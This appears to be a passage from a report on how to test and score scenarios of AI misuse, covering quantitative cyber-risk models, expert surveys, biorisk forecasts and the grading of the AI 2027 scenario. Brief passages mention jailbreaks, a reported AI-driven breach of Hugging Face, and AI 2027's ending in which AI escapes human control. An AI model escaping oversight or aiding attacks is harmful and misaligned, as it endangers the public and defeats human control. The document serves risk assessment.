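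Theory did not usually persuade the sceptics in the same study, but they said real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their views. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in 2026 seems to be such a demonstration, though it involved no lethal technology. Sceptics who dismiss each new demonstration without saying what would persuade them are as hard to refute as believers who explain away each year that passes without a catastrophe.

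These replies work only if the writer names the assumptions and signposts in advance. Otherwise there are several ways to rescue a failed scenario, and the simplest is to move the date. This can be honest, but it should lower the writer's confidence that the event will happen at all. Suppose a writer gives the payment outage a 40 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028, a 30 percent chance of happening in 2029 to 2031, and a 30 percent chance of never happening. If 2028 ends without an outage, the other two possibilities rise to 50 percent each. The writer can reasonably say that an outage in 2029 to 2031 is now more likely than before. But the chance that it will happen at all has fallen from 70 percent to 50 percent, and a writer who moves the date and stays just as confident has ignored the evidence. The original date should stay on record as a miss, since anyone scoring published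 forecasts will need it.

Warnings that prevent what they predict are harder to test. If the processor reads the scenario, sets up a second payment route and never suffers a long outage, the warning may have worked or may have been unnecessary. Dewar's method has the same problem. Dewar admits that it's difficult to measure directly how many surprises the method has prevented, and according to the 1993 report, watching a single plan over time can't prove its worth without a competing plan for comparison.

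Comparing similar processors can also help test the claim that the warning prevented a wave of outages. Suppose 20 processors set up a second route, 20 similar ones don't, and none of the 40 has a long outage in five years. The claim then looks weak, because the second route can't explain why the unprotected processors were safe. If attackers instead stop payments at three processors in each group, and only the unprotected ones suffer heavy losses, the claim looks much stronger. A global catastrophe has no comparison group, but investigators can still check whether anyone attempted the attack and which barrier stopped it.

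A writer who describes a biological attack may have good reason to omit the steps that would help an attacker, but readers then can't tell a strong argument from an unsupported one. Jackson and colleagues call for independent evaluation and "tiered disclosure", in which different readers see different amounts of detail. The writer could publish the actors, the assumptions and the observations that would count against them, and show the dangerous steps only to vetted reviewers. The reviewers could then report whether each step has support without explaining how to do it. Everyone else would still have to trust the reviewers, so it matters who chooses them and whether they can publish an unfavourable verdict. Giving the reviewers a dated copy at the start would also stop the writer from quietly changing an assumption after a test has gone badly.

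## Evidence from quantitative risk models

A quantitative risk model gives each step of a scenario a probability or quantity and combines them to estimate, for example, how often an attack would succeed and what it would cost. Even if a payment processor's managers knew every assumption behind the outage scenario, they would need these estimates to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and its co-authors published one of the first attempts to quantify the risk of AI misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

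### The loss formula

Each model estimates the expected loss from one kind of attack over a year:

yearly loss = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose five groups can attack the payment processor. Each tries twice a year, and 1 percent of attempts stop payments for 21 days, costing $2.1 billion each time. (The figures in this and the other invented examples are illustrative.) The expected loss is 5 × 2 × 0.01 × $2.1 billion = $210 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts per group to four a year and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected loss is 5 × 4 × 0.03 × $2.1 billion = $1.26 billion a year, six times as much.

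Neither figure describes a typical year, because without AI about nine years in ten would pass with no long outage, and losses in the other year would be at least $2.1 billion. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one long outage in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 percent without AI and 1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46 percent with it.

The formula also treats its four factors as independent, though a higher success rate would probably attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models omit this link. If the higher success rate attracted three more groups, the expected loss with AI would be about $2 billion a year, nearly ten times the baseline.

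### The probability of success

The payment attack has three steps, so its probability of success is a product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps went well:

P(success) = P(get in) × P(stop payments, if they get in) × P(outlast the engineers, if they stop payments)

This might be 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 1 percent without AI and 0.15 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 3 percent with AI.

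A risk model should estimate each step's success rate among attackers who passed the previous step, because they tend to be better than average at the next one. For example, suppose that half of all groups are skilled and pass each of two steps 90 percent of the time, while the other half pass each step 10 percent of the time. The overall chance of passing both steps is 41 percent, not the 25 percent found by multiplying the average success rates of 50 percent. Most groups that pass the first step are skilled, so 82 percent of the groups that pass the first step also pass the second.

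Murray and colleagues represent these links with a Bayesian network, in which each node is an event or quantity and arrows show which nodes affect which others. If attackers need two things to succeed, the network multiplies the two probabilities. If either is enough and attackers can try both, it uses an OR rule. For example, if attackers have a 10 percent chance of getting in from outside and an independent 5 percent chance of getting in through an insider, their total chance is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5 percent. If trying one route rules out the other, their chance is only that of the route they choose.

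Representing every link between risk factors would be a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop on AI risk modelling with 22 experts, point out that ten factors have 45 possible pairs. SaferAI's cyber models include only some of the links. Experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, and the AI's score on a test affects many steps at once, which accounts for some of the remaining correlation between steps.

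### From scenario to estimate in six steps

The full method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities in one count, so the researchers keep those that are realistic, historically common and likely to change with AI.
2. Build the models. Each scenario has the four factors in the loss formula, and the probability of success is broken into steps. The cyber models take these from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides attackers' work into 14 objectives.
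3. Set a baseline. The researchers estimate every factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI, using past incidents, industry reports and expert review.
4. Choose indicators. These are measurable signs of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a benchmark (a standardised test).
5. Estimate uplift. Experts say what value each factor would take if a given benchmark task were the hardest one the attackers' AI could do.
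6. Propagate uncertainty. A computer repeatedly draws random values for the factors from the experts' ranges and calculates the loss each time, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation.

In the fifth step, experts can answer questions about tasks that no AI can do yet, so the model also produces estimates for future systems.

In the sixth step, the computer picks one expert at random and takes every value in that draw from that person, which preserves differences in the experts' overall outlook. Suppose one expert expects 2 attempts per group each year and a 1 percent success rate, while another expects 8 attempts and 5 percent. The first expects 0.02 successes per group each year and the second expects 0.4, for an average of 0.21. Picking an expert separately for each value would lower the average to 0.15, because it would often pair one expert's high number with the other's low one.

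### Nine models of cyberattacks

The nine cyber scenarios range from amateurs who redirect invoices to state agencies that steal secrets. In one, criminals use ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, 10 groups each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4 percent of attacks succeed, and each success costs about $0.8 million, for a total of roughly $102 million a year.

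All nine risk models use two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For the small-firm ransomware model, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited estimated uplift. Each had to make 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each, and then revise them after a group discussion. Repeating this for every model would have taken too long, so the other eight rely on simulated experts, which were copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five invented professional profiles. One human expert checked their answers for implausible values.

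In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss. The largest proportional increase was in phishing (deceptive messages) by amateurs. The factor in the four-factor formula that contributed most varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. In most of the models, AI that could do every task in both benchmarks would increase the loss further.

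How much AI adds to the risk is far less certain. In the small-firm ransomware model, the simulated experts' estimate of the most likely number of groups rose from 10 to 12 with the AI of the time, and to about 18 with AI that could do every benchmark task. Their estimate of the most likely recovery cost per attack rose from $650,000 to about $700,000 and $760,000, respectively. Human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk for the same model, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

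This gap comes mainly from quantities, such as the number of attackers. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, so if two of the three quantities in the formula are 70 percent lower, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of what it would otherwise be.

The human estimates have problems too. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value with AI that was only a third as high. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

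The two scenarios in which risk fell were espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts thought that AI would sometimes mislead or slow down these attackers. But part of the decrease comes from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the method calculates the average as:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If a baseline ranges from 2 to 100 attackers and 10 is most likely, the average is about 24. If a simulated expert estimates that with AI the range is 5 to 20 and 12 is most likely, the average is about 12. The expected loss halves even though the expert thinks AI increases the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave ranges much narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, so the same problem may also have made some of the seven increases look too small.

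The large increase for phishing also warrants some caution, because phishing depends on manipulating people (social engineering), which neither benchmark tests. The simulated experts had to infer an AI system's ability to deceive people from its ability to solve technical puzzles.

For the payment outage, the most relevant question is whether AI helps attackers take on larger targets. The ransomware models show more groups attacking small firms but little change for large ones. In the models of state attacks on infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more for large facilities than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew more for small ones. These results give some support to the worry that AI will increase the number of ordinary attacks more than the size of the biggest ones. If so, a single-incident rule would miss much of the harm.

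Newer AI models have since overtaken the ones behind these results. At the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 55 percent of the Cybench tasks, and the best system on BountyBench could complete 12.5 percent. Murray and colleagues advise against using the risk models' exact numbers for decisions, and suggest using the models for comparisons, such as which defences to improve first.

The models also assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities. If safeguards stopped the payment attackers from getting AI help 80 percent of the time, the expected loss would be 0.2 × $1.26 billion + 0.8 × $210 million = $420 million a year. Blocked attackers may still attack without AI, so better safeguards would move the loss towards the $210 million baseline rather than zero.

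### What expected loss leaves out

One irreversible disaster and many small, quickly fixed problems can have the same expected yearly loss. All three scenarios in this table have an expected loss of $210 million a year.

| Scenario (all figures illustrative) | Events a year | Loss per event | Chance of an event above $1 billion in a year | Recovery | Expected lasting loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
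| Short local outages | 21 | $10 million | Close to zero | Complete within a month | None |
| 21-day payment outage | 0.1 | $2.1 billion | 9.6% | $1.2 billion made up within a year | $90 million |
| Permanent loss of a city's port | 0.001 | $210 billion | 0.1% | None | $210 million |

A business that cares only about its average costs might treat the three scenarios alike, but a government probably shouldn't. A government can learn from the first few local outages and prevent later ones, whereas losing the port even once would be permanent. The last column separates the scenarios by reversibility, but its figure for the port is still an average over a thousand years, so the chance of a very large event has to appear alongside it.

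Expected loss also does not measure speed. A $2.1 billion loss counts the same whether it builds up over an hour or 21 days, although engineers could stop the slower one before it reached that total.

### Adding recovery time

The formula treats each attempt as either a success or a failure, but real attacks can partly succeed. In the payment example without AI, 4 percent of attempts stop payments, but only a quarter of these shutdowns last 21 days. If the others last seven days and cost $700 million each, they add 10 × 0.03 × $700 million = $210 million a year, as much as the long outages. With AI, the shorter outages add $630 million a year, and the total rises from $420 million to $1.89 billion, a 4.5-fold increase instead of a sixfold one.

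A model can include these cases by counting every shutdown as a success and making restoration time a separate node in the network, so that the damage depends on how long the outage lasts. Losses reach $1 billion after ten days. If restoration takes longer than that, the response comes too late and the response window is negative, which happens in 25 percent of shutdowns without AI and 40 percent with it.

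Restoration time is also a natural place to include AI's help to defenders, which SaferAI's models leave out. Suppose engineers' use of AI cuts the share of shutdowns that last 21 days from 40 percent to 10 percent. The yearly chance of a long outage then falls from 46 percent to 14 percent. That is still above the original 9.6 percent, but a model that included only the attackers' use of AI would greatly overstate the increase.

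### Adding the spread of losses

The Monte Carlo simulations in SaferAI's models show only how uncertain the experts are about the average annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. If every expert were sure that the payment processor's expected loss was $210 million a year, the simulation would return $210 million every time, even though actual annual losses would still vary between zero and several billion dollars.

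To capture both kinds of uncertainty, the simulation needs a second loop. The first loop draws values for the factors, as before. The second uses those values to simulate a year, in which each attempt either succeeds or fails. If half of the draws used the attackers' success rate and number of attempts without AI, and the other half used the higher values with AI, about 28 percent of simulated years would include a long outage. The simulation could also estimate how often losses exceed $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion. Murray and colleagues list a two-loop simulation as a possible extension, but leave it out to keep their first models simple.

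A second loop helps only if the damage estimates include rare extremes. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and the other costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will estimate $1 million. Murray and colleagues expect some factors, especially damage per attack, to have such extremes. They think their method probably underestimates total risk in these cases, and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

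Even with a complete distribution, someone has to decide how small the chance of an irreversible loss should be. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues found that all five fields they examined, including nuclear power and finance, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They argue that AI needs both, but guarantees are hard to give for systems whose internal workings even their developers don't fully understand. For the payment outage, the processor could provide part of the guarantee, for example through a second payment route that shares no equipment with the first.

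### Checking a risk model

Engineers can check a flood model against past floods, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI misuse. Jackson and colleagues say that validation is among the least developed parts of AI risk modelling, and that waiting for disasters to provide the data would defeat the purpose of modelling them.

Models of common attacks are easier to test. The baseline for ransomware against small firms implies 10 × 200 × 0.064 = 128 successful attacks a year. If AI were expected to raise this tenfold, investigators could look for about 1,280. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly harm figures don't change, this is significant evidence against the model. But victims often hide attacks, and sources can give very different figures for the same kind of harm. Better defences could also hold down successful attacks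 even if the model correctly estimated how much AI helps attackers.

Five years without a long payment outage would favour the figures without AI over those with AI by almost 13 to 1. But these rates are high for a catastrophe, and years without an event are much weaker evidence when the probabilities are small.

Researchers can also check a model's results against outside estimates. The ransomware baseline implies that the 10 groups take about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaling this up to an estimated 3,000 people in the trade gives about $600 million, not far from one estimate of $813 million for worldwide ransom payments in 2024. This supports the total but not the separate factors, because twice as many attacks with half the success rate would give the same income.

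Murray and colleagues tested whether reviewers were paying attention by giving one expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one person and showed only that he could spot bad baseline numbers, which is easier than judging the effects of future AI.

Jackson and colleagues suggest two further checks. A sensitivity analysis varies each factor to see how much the result changes. If experts put the number of payment attacks per group between 1 and 4 and the success rate between 0.1 and 10 percent, the success rate matters far more because it could change the loss a hundredfold. The second check is whether the factors rank the same in importance when different experts supply the numbers. A model can pass both checks and still be wrong, so they also recommend testing parts of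 it against experiments. This test is fair only if the researchers record the model's prediction before using the experiment's result to adjust the model.

Simulated experts complicate these estimates because they are built from the same kind of technology whose risk they are estimating. A widespread misconception in AI training data could affect every simulated expert at once, and their agreement would then be little evidence that they were right. Murray and colleagues found less variation among the simulated experts than among the human ones, and could not tell whether this reflected real agreement or profiles that were too similar.

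A model that passes its checks can still go out of date. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the evidence and level of confidence behind each assumption, and updating the model after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack. By that standard, the nine cyber models are due for an update. Different organizations often hold the information needed. For example, an AI developer can see how attackers use its service, while only the payment processor may know that its latest recovery drill failed.

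### Estimating losses or setting thresholds

A set of scenario models can be useful for choosing defences but unsuitable for showing that an AI system is safe. Nine scenarios cover only part of the possible harm, so Jackson and colleagues suggest treating totals from such models as lower bounds. A low total might mean that the risk is low or that the models leave out the worst scenarios.

Their paper compares SaferAI's method with a rival method that some of them proposed earlier in 2026. Researchers behind both methods contributed, so the comparison isn't independent. The rival method uses one Bayesian network to represent the factors, including defences, that together determine whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold. Crossing it could trigger a response such as a mandatory audit or a pause in deployment.

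How accurate the model has to be depends on its purpose. Suppose a regulator requires an audit if the yearly chance of a long payment outage is above 20 percent. The estimates are 9.6 percent without AI and 46 percent with it, so moderate errors in either wouldn't change the decision. If the limit were 10 percent, a small error in the estimate without AI could change it. A processor choosing between better monitoring and a second payment route has less need for the exact overall probability, but needs to know which steps each measure would affect.

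Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models. They consider it a good sign if the same measure works best across the models, even if the loss estimates differ. Such agreement would be more convincing if the models didn't share benchmarks or simulated experts.

In the threshold method, a node with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 8 combinations, and one with ten causes needs 1,024, most of which no expert could estimate with much confidence. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who respond to each other. One solution is to repeat the nodes for each time period. For the payment outage, this could mean a copy for each day, with the attackers' actions on day 4 depending on what the engineers repaired on day 3.

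## Evidence from expert surveys and forecasts

For the cyber risk models, experts estimated one step or quantity at a time. Researchers can also ask experts how likely a whole catastrophe is. This is quicker and works even for harms that nobody knows how to break into steps, but it leaves each expert to imagine what the catastrophe would look like.

### A survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The Delphi study had rounds in September, October and November 2025, and participants saw the group's answers and reasons. A total of 214 people completed all three rounds.

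For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this for two policy conditions. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

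Examples of catastrophic harm were more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm such as "authoritarian lock-in". The financial threshold is 100 times California's, and the payment outage would have to last 1,000 days to reach $100 billion.

| Risk | Experts in this area | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
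|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |

Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high. Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent each would give an 85 percent chance of at least one, but these risks overlap. For example, one AI-assisted attack could count under both of the first two rows in the table.

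The percentages are also averages, so a few very worried experts can raise them a lot. If, for example, nine experts said 5 percent and one said 80 percent, the average would be 12.5 percent. This matters because the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. The intervals show how much an average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far all of them might be wrong.

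The drop from 21 to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks is hard to attribute to any particular policy. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined different ones. Risks that started higher also had more room to fall.

### What the experts were rating

The three risks in the table are broad categories rather than specific scenarios. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone attacker with an off-the-shelf AI tool, along with cases in between. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm from misuse, AI that pursues its own goals, and simple failure. "Power centralization" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which can happen without a coup or any intent to harm.

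MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told experts to use the highest level of harm that applied, so a risk also counted as catastrophic if it crossed the threshold for any one kind of harm. Cyberattacks could probably cause $100 billion in damage much more easily than 1 million deaths. The 21 percent could therefore mostly reflect financial losses.

The question didn't specify whether the $100 billion had to come from one attack. One anonymous participant evidently counted cumulative losses, arguing that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. The participant gave no source for this, but anyone who believed it would have to rate the catastrophe as nearly certain, while someone who pictured a single $100 billion attack could reasonably give it a very low probability. An average of their answers doesn't estimate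 the probability of either a single attack that large or cumulative losses of that size.

The same participant expected society to recover from these attacks if it got good at rebuilding, as people do in earthquake zones. The comment box was the only place to record this view about reversibility. Saeri and colleagues' severity scale mentions reversibility only in its descriptions of environmental damage and, by implication, in the phrase "authoritarian lock-in". The survey had no question about speed. A $100 billion loss would get the same rating whether it took an hour or four years, and whether or not anyone could repair the damage.

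The way experts were selected may have raised the estimates. Participants rated only risks they said they knew about, and people often specialise in what worries them. Some participants nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whom the researchers contacted directly or through colleagues' nominations, only 20 percent completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

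The researchers also asked all the experts, not only the specialists, to pick the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8 percent. This gives some support to that risk's high ranking but doesn't support the figure of 21 percent.

### Forecasts of a defined epidemic

FRI, which developed the conditional trees, has asked the much narrower question of how large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) might affect the risk of an epidemic. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

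The median expert put the baseline at 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. Participants also considered AI that would let 10 or 50 percent of non-experts synthesise influenza.

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* then estimated the effect of two safeguards. The first would require developers to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals). The second would require companies selling synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Participants estimated that the two together would bring the risk back close to the baseline. These safeguards are much more specific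 than "pragmatic mitigations", so a government could tell whether it had adopted them.

An annual risk of 1.5 percent comes to about 7 percent over five years. That is a third of the Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks, even though the Delphi study set a death threshold ten times as high. The two panels may not disagree, since the Delphi category also includes financial losses and many other weapons.

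FRI's "human-caused" outcome seems to include accidental releases from laboratories, so it isn't purely misuse either. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, comes closer by specifying a lone terrorist. It estimates how the annual chance of an epidemic would change if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise influenza-like pathogens by 10 percentage points and also produced significant results in a study of attack operations. Its model draws on historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events, so readers who reject the result can look for the input that seems wrong. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) gave their own estimates of the annual deaths.

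### Why conditional questions test more

Suppose two forecasters both put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.54 percent, and both would put it at 0.3 percent if AI could not match the virologists. The first thinks AI has a 20 percent chance of matching them, which would raise the risk to 1.5 percent. The second thinks AI has an 80 percent chance, but that this would raise the risk only to 0.6 percent:

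First forecaster: 0.20 × 1.5% + 0.80 × 0.3% = 0.54%

Second forecaster: 0.80 × 0.6% + 0.20 × 0.3% = 0.54%

The two forecasters disagree about whether the capability matters, an assumption the scenario depends on. Their conditional estimates show this disagreement, but the overall probability does not. The conditional estimates also commit each forecaster to a response before any epidemic occurs. If AI passes the test, the first should move to 1.5 percent and the second to 0.6 percent.

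The median expert in FRI's study did not expect AI to have these capabilities before 2030. However, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that joint research with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio indicated that AI already had some of them. Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply that the risk is now closer to 1.5 percent than 0.3 percent, unless safeguards have offset the increase.

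The experts could object that they had imagined the AI of the 2030s, which would be better at many other things an attacker needs. If a weaker model can match the virologists, passing the test may mean less than the experts thought. The objection is reasonable because a conditional probability doesn't show that the named capability causes the extra risk. But an expert who makes it should name the harder test that would justify an estimate of 1.5 percent, since otherwise any test could be dismissed as too easy once a model passes it.

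The 1.5 percent figure is almost impossible to check, because a hundred years without such an epidemic would favour an annual risk of 0.3 percent over one of 1.5 percent by only about 3.4 to 1. So the conditional question makes it much easier to test whether a scenario's early steps are happening, but does little to show how likely the last step is.

### Scoring a dated story

A writer can also date the early steps of a scenario so that people can score them. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, does this in unusual detail. It is mainly about AI that automates AI research and becomes superintelligent, rather than about misuse, and in one of its two endings the AI escapes human control and kills almost everyone. But it makes enough dated predictions to show how scoring works.

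In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that its detail makes it less likely to come true but values the specific hypotheses it provides. The authors therefore estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, rather than grading it as simply true or false. A score of 1 means reality is on pace, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast.

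AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, though this varied widely between measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the AI 2027 scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025. It rose to only 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

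Even a numerical prediction can be hard to score. Measured by the length of coding task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they originally shared, which contained an error. A score based on what they published would use the lower figure.

The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging the categories gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75 percent. The authors sensibly preferred to average the categories, although this gave a less favorable result, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power.

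In the summer of 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) graded the story again and put AI progress at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace, with 75 percent as a working figure. The increase from 65 percent doesn't by itself show that AI sped up, because the new grading dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The update also recorded clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects as the story predicted, and leading American companies were less secure than predicted.

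A few of the 2025 predictions concern misuse. In the story, a leading company's AI is a good hacker by late 2025 and could offer substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons. The authors judged AI's help to human hackers "very strong" but were unsure how well AI could hack alone. The breach of Hugging Face a few months later has largely settled that question. They considered the biological weapons prediction on track because the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised the risk levels they assigned to their models. Those higher risk levels are evidence of what the companies thought their models could do, but not of whether any terrorist has benefited.

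*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021 that also attached dates to events. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as remarkably accurate about AI progress, but lists a rise in AI-generated propaganda among the predictions that failed. One failed prediction about misuse proves little, but it is a reminder that people don't always use a capability for harm as soon as it exists.

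*AI 2027* was graded by its own writers, who had chances to score themselves generously, although they published the spreadsheet behind the numbers. An outside grader may be stricter. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside assessment of another well-known set of AI predictions, marks the claim about human-level AI by 2027 as "open" and the claim about later superintelligence as "pending". It does not count two other claims as successes, despite favourable headlines.

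Even if *AI 2027* scores well on its predictions for 2025, that is only weak evidence for its catastrophic ending, because many scenarios without a catastrophe include the same revenue and test scores. For illustration, suppose a reader initially gives a 10 percent chance to fast progress that ends in catastrophe, 40 percent to fast progress that ends well, and 50 percent to slow progress. If the observed pace has a probability of 60 percent under either fast scenario and 10 percent under the slow one, the three chances become about 17, 69 and 14 percent. Catastrophe is now more likely than before, but fast progress that ends well is still four times as likely. Only an observation that is more probable under one fast scenario than the other could change that ratio.

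### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Some critics think governments should ignore probabilities of this kind. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, deriving the number from a theory, or relying on personal judgement. They say that human extinction from AI has no similar past events and no adequate theory, so forecasters must rely on judgement, and their judgements vary enormously. In a 2022 FRI tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

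A good track record wouldn't settle whose estimates of rare events are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts for the more accurate forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better. A habit of exaggerating rare dangers is therefore practically undetectable, and the same rule penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

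Their essay is about extinction, and only some misuse forecasts are similarly hard to check. Ransomware attacks on small firms happen often enough to check forecasts against the record. A human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths is much closer to extinction in this respect, and FRI's baseline of 0.3 percent is in the range where nobody could detect whether forecasters habitually guess too high.

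*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress well. This works for the condition in a conditional question, such as whether AI will match the virologists by 2028, but much less well for the chance of an epidemic if it does. Skill at predicting AI progress may not carry over to predicting epidemics.

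Forecasters have misjudged AI progress in both directions. FRI's experts expected some of the biological capabilities years later than they arrived. According to a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, an influential forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, when the real figure was about 200 percent. In a survey about 2025, forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half but overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88 percent when the actual result was 81 percent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, doubts that forecasters as a whole should change their views much because of such overestimates. Experts' underestimates of capabilities don't justify raising every estimate of harm, because the same experts could be overestimating how much harm people will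 do with AI.

Unreliable probabilities don't justify inaction either. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil (the blog's former name), argues that people who can't estimate the risk also can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. He favours policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but argues that analysts have tools for handling uncertainty other than asking for a probability.

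One such approach is to calculate how high the probability must be to change a decision. Suppose a second payment route costs $20 million a year and would prevent the entire $2.1 billion loss from a long outage. The route is worth buying if the annual chance of such an outage is above about 1 percent ($20 million ÷ $2.1 billion). If one expert puts the chance at 3 percent and another at 30 percent, the processor should buy the route whichever is right. If their estimates were 0.1 percent and 3 percent, the processor would need better evidence before deciding.

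## Evidence from experiments and capability tests

Researchers can test some of the assumptions behind a catastrophic scenario, even though they may never be able to check the forecast itself, such as an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. They can measure whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work, or have a model attack a simulated company network. Each test covers one or two of a scenario's assumptions, under conditions that the researchers chose. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside those conditions.

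### Novices in a laboratory

Scenarios in which a few amateurs release a pathogen assume that AI can make up for a lack of laboratory training. Red-team studies in 2024, in which people played the attackers, mostly tested planning on paper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption in a working laboratory.

The study randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but no chatbots. The other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who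 had used AI.

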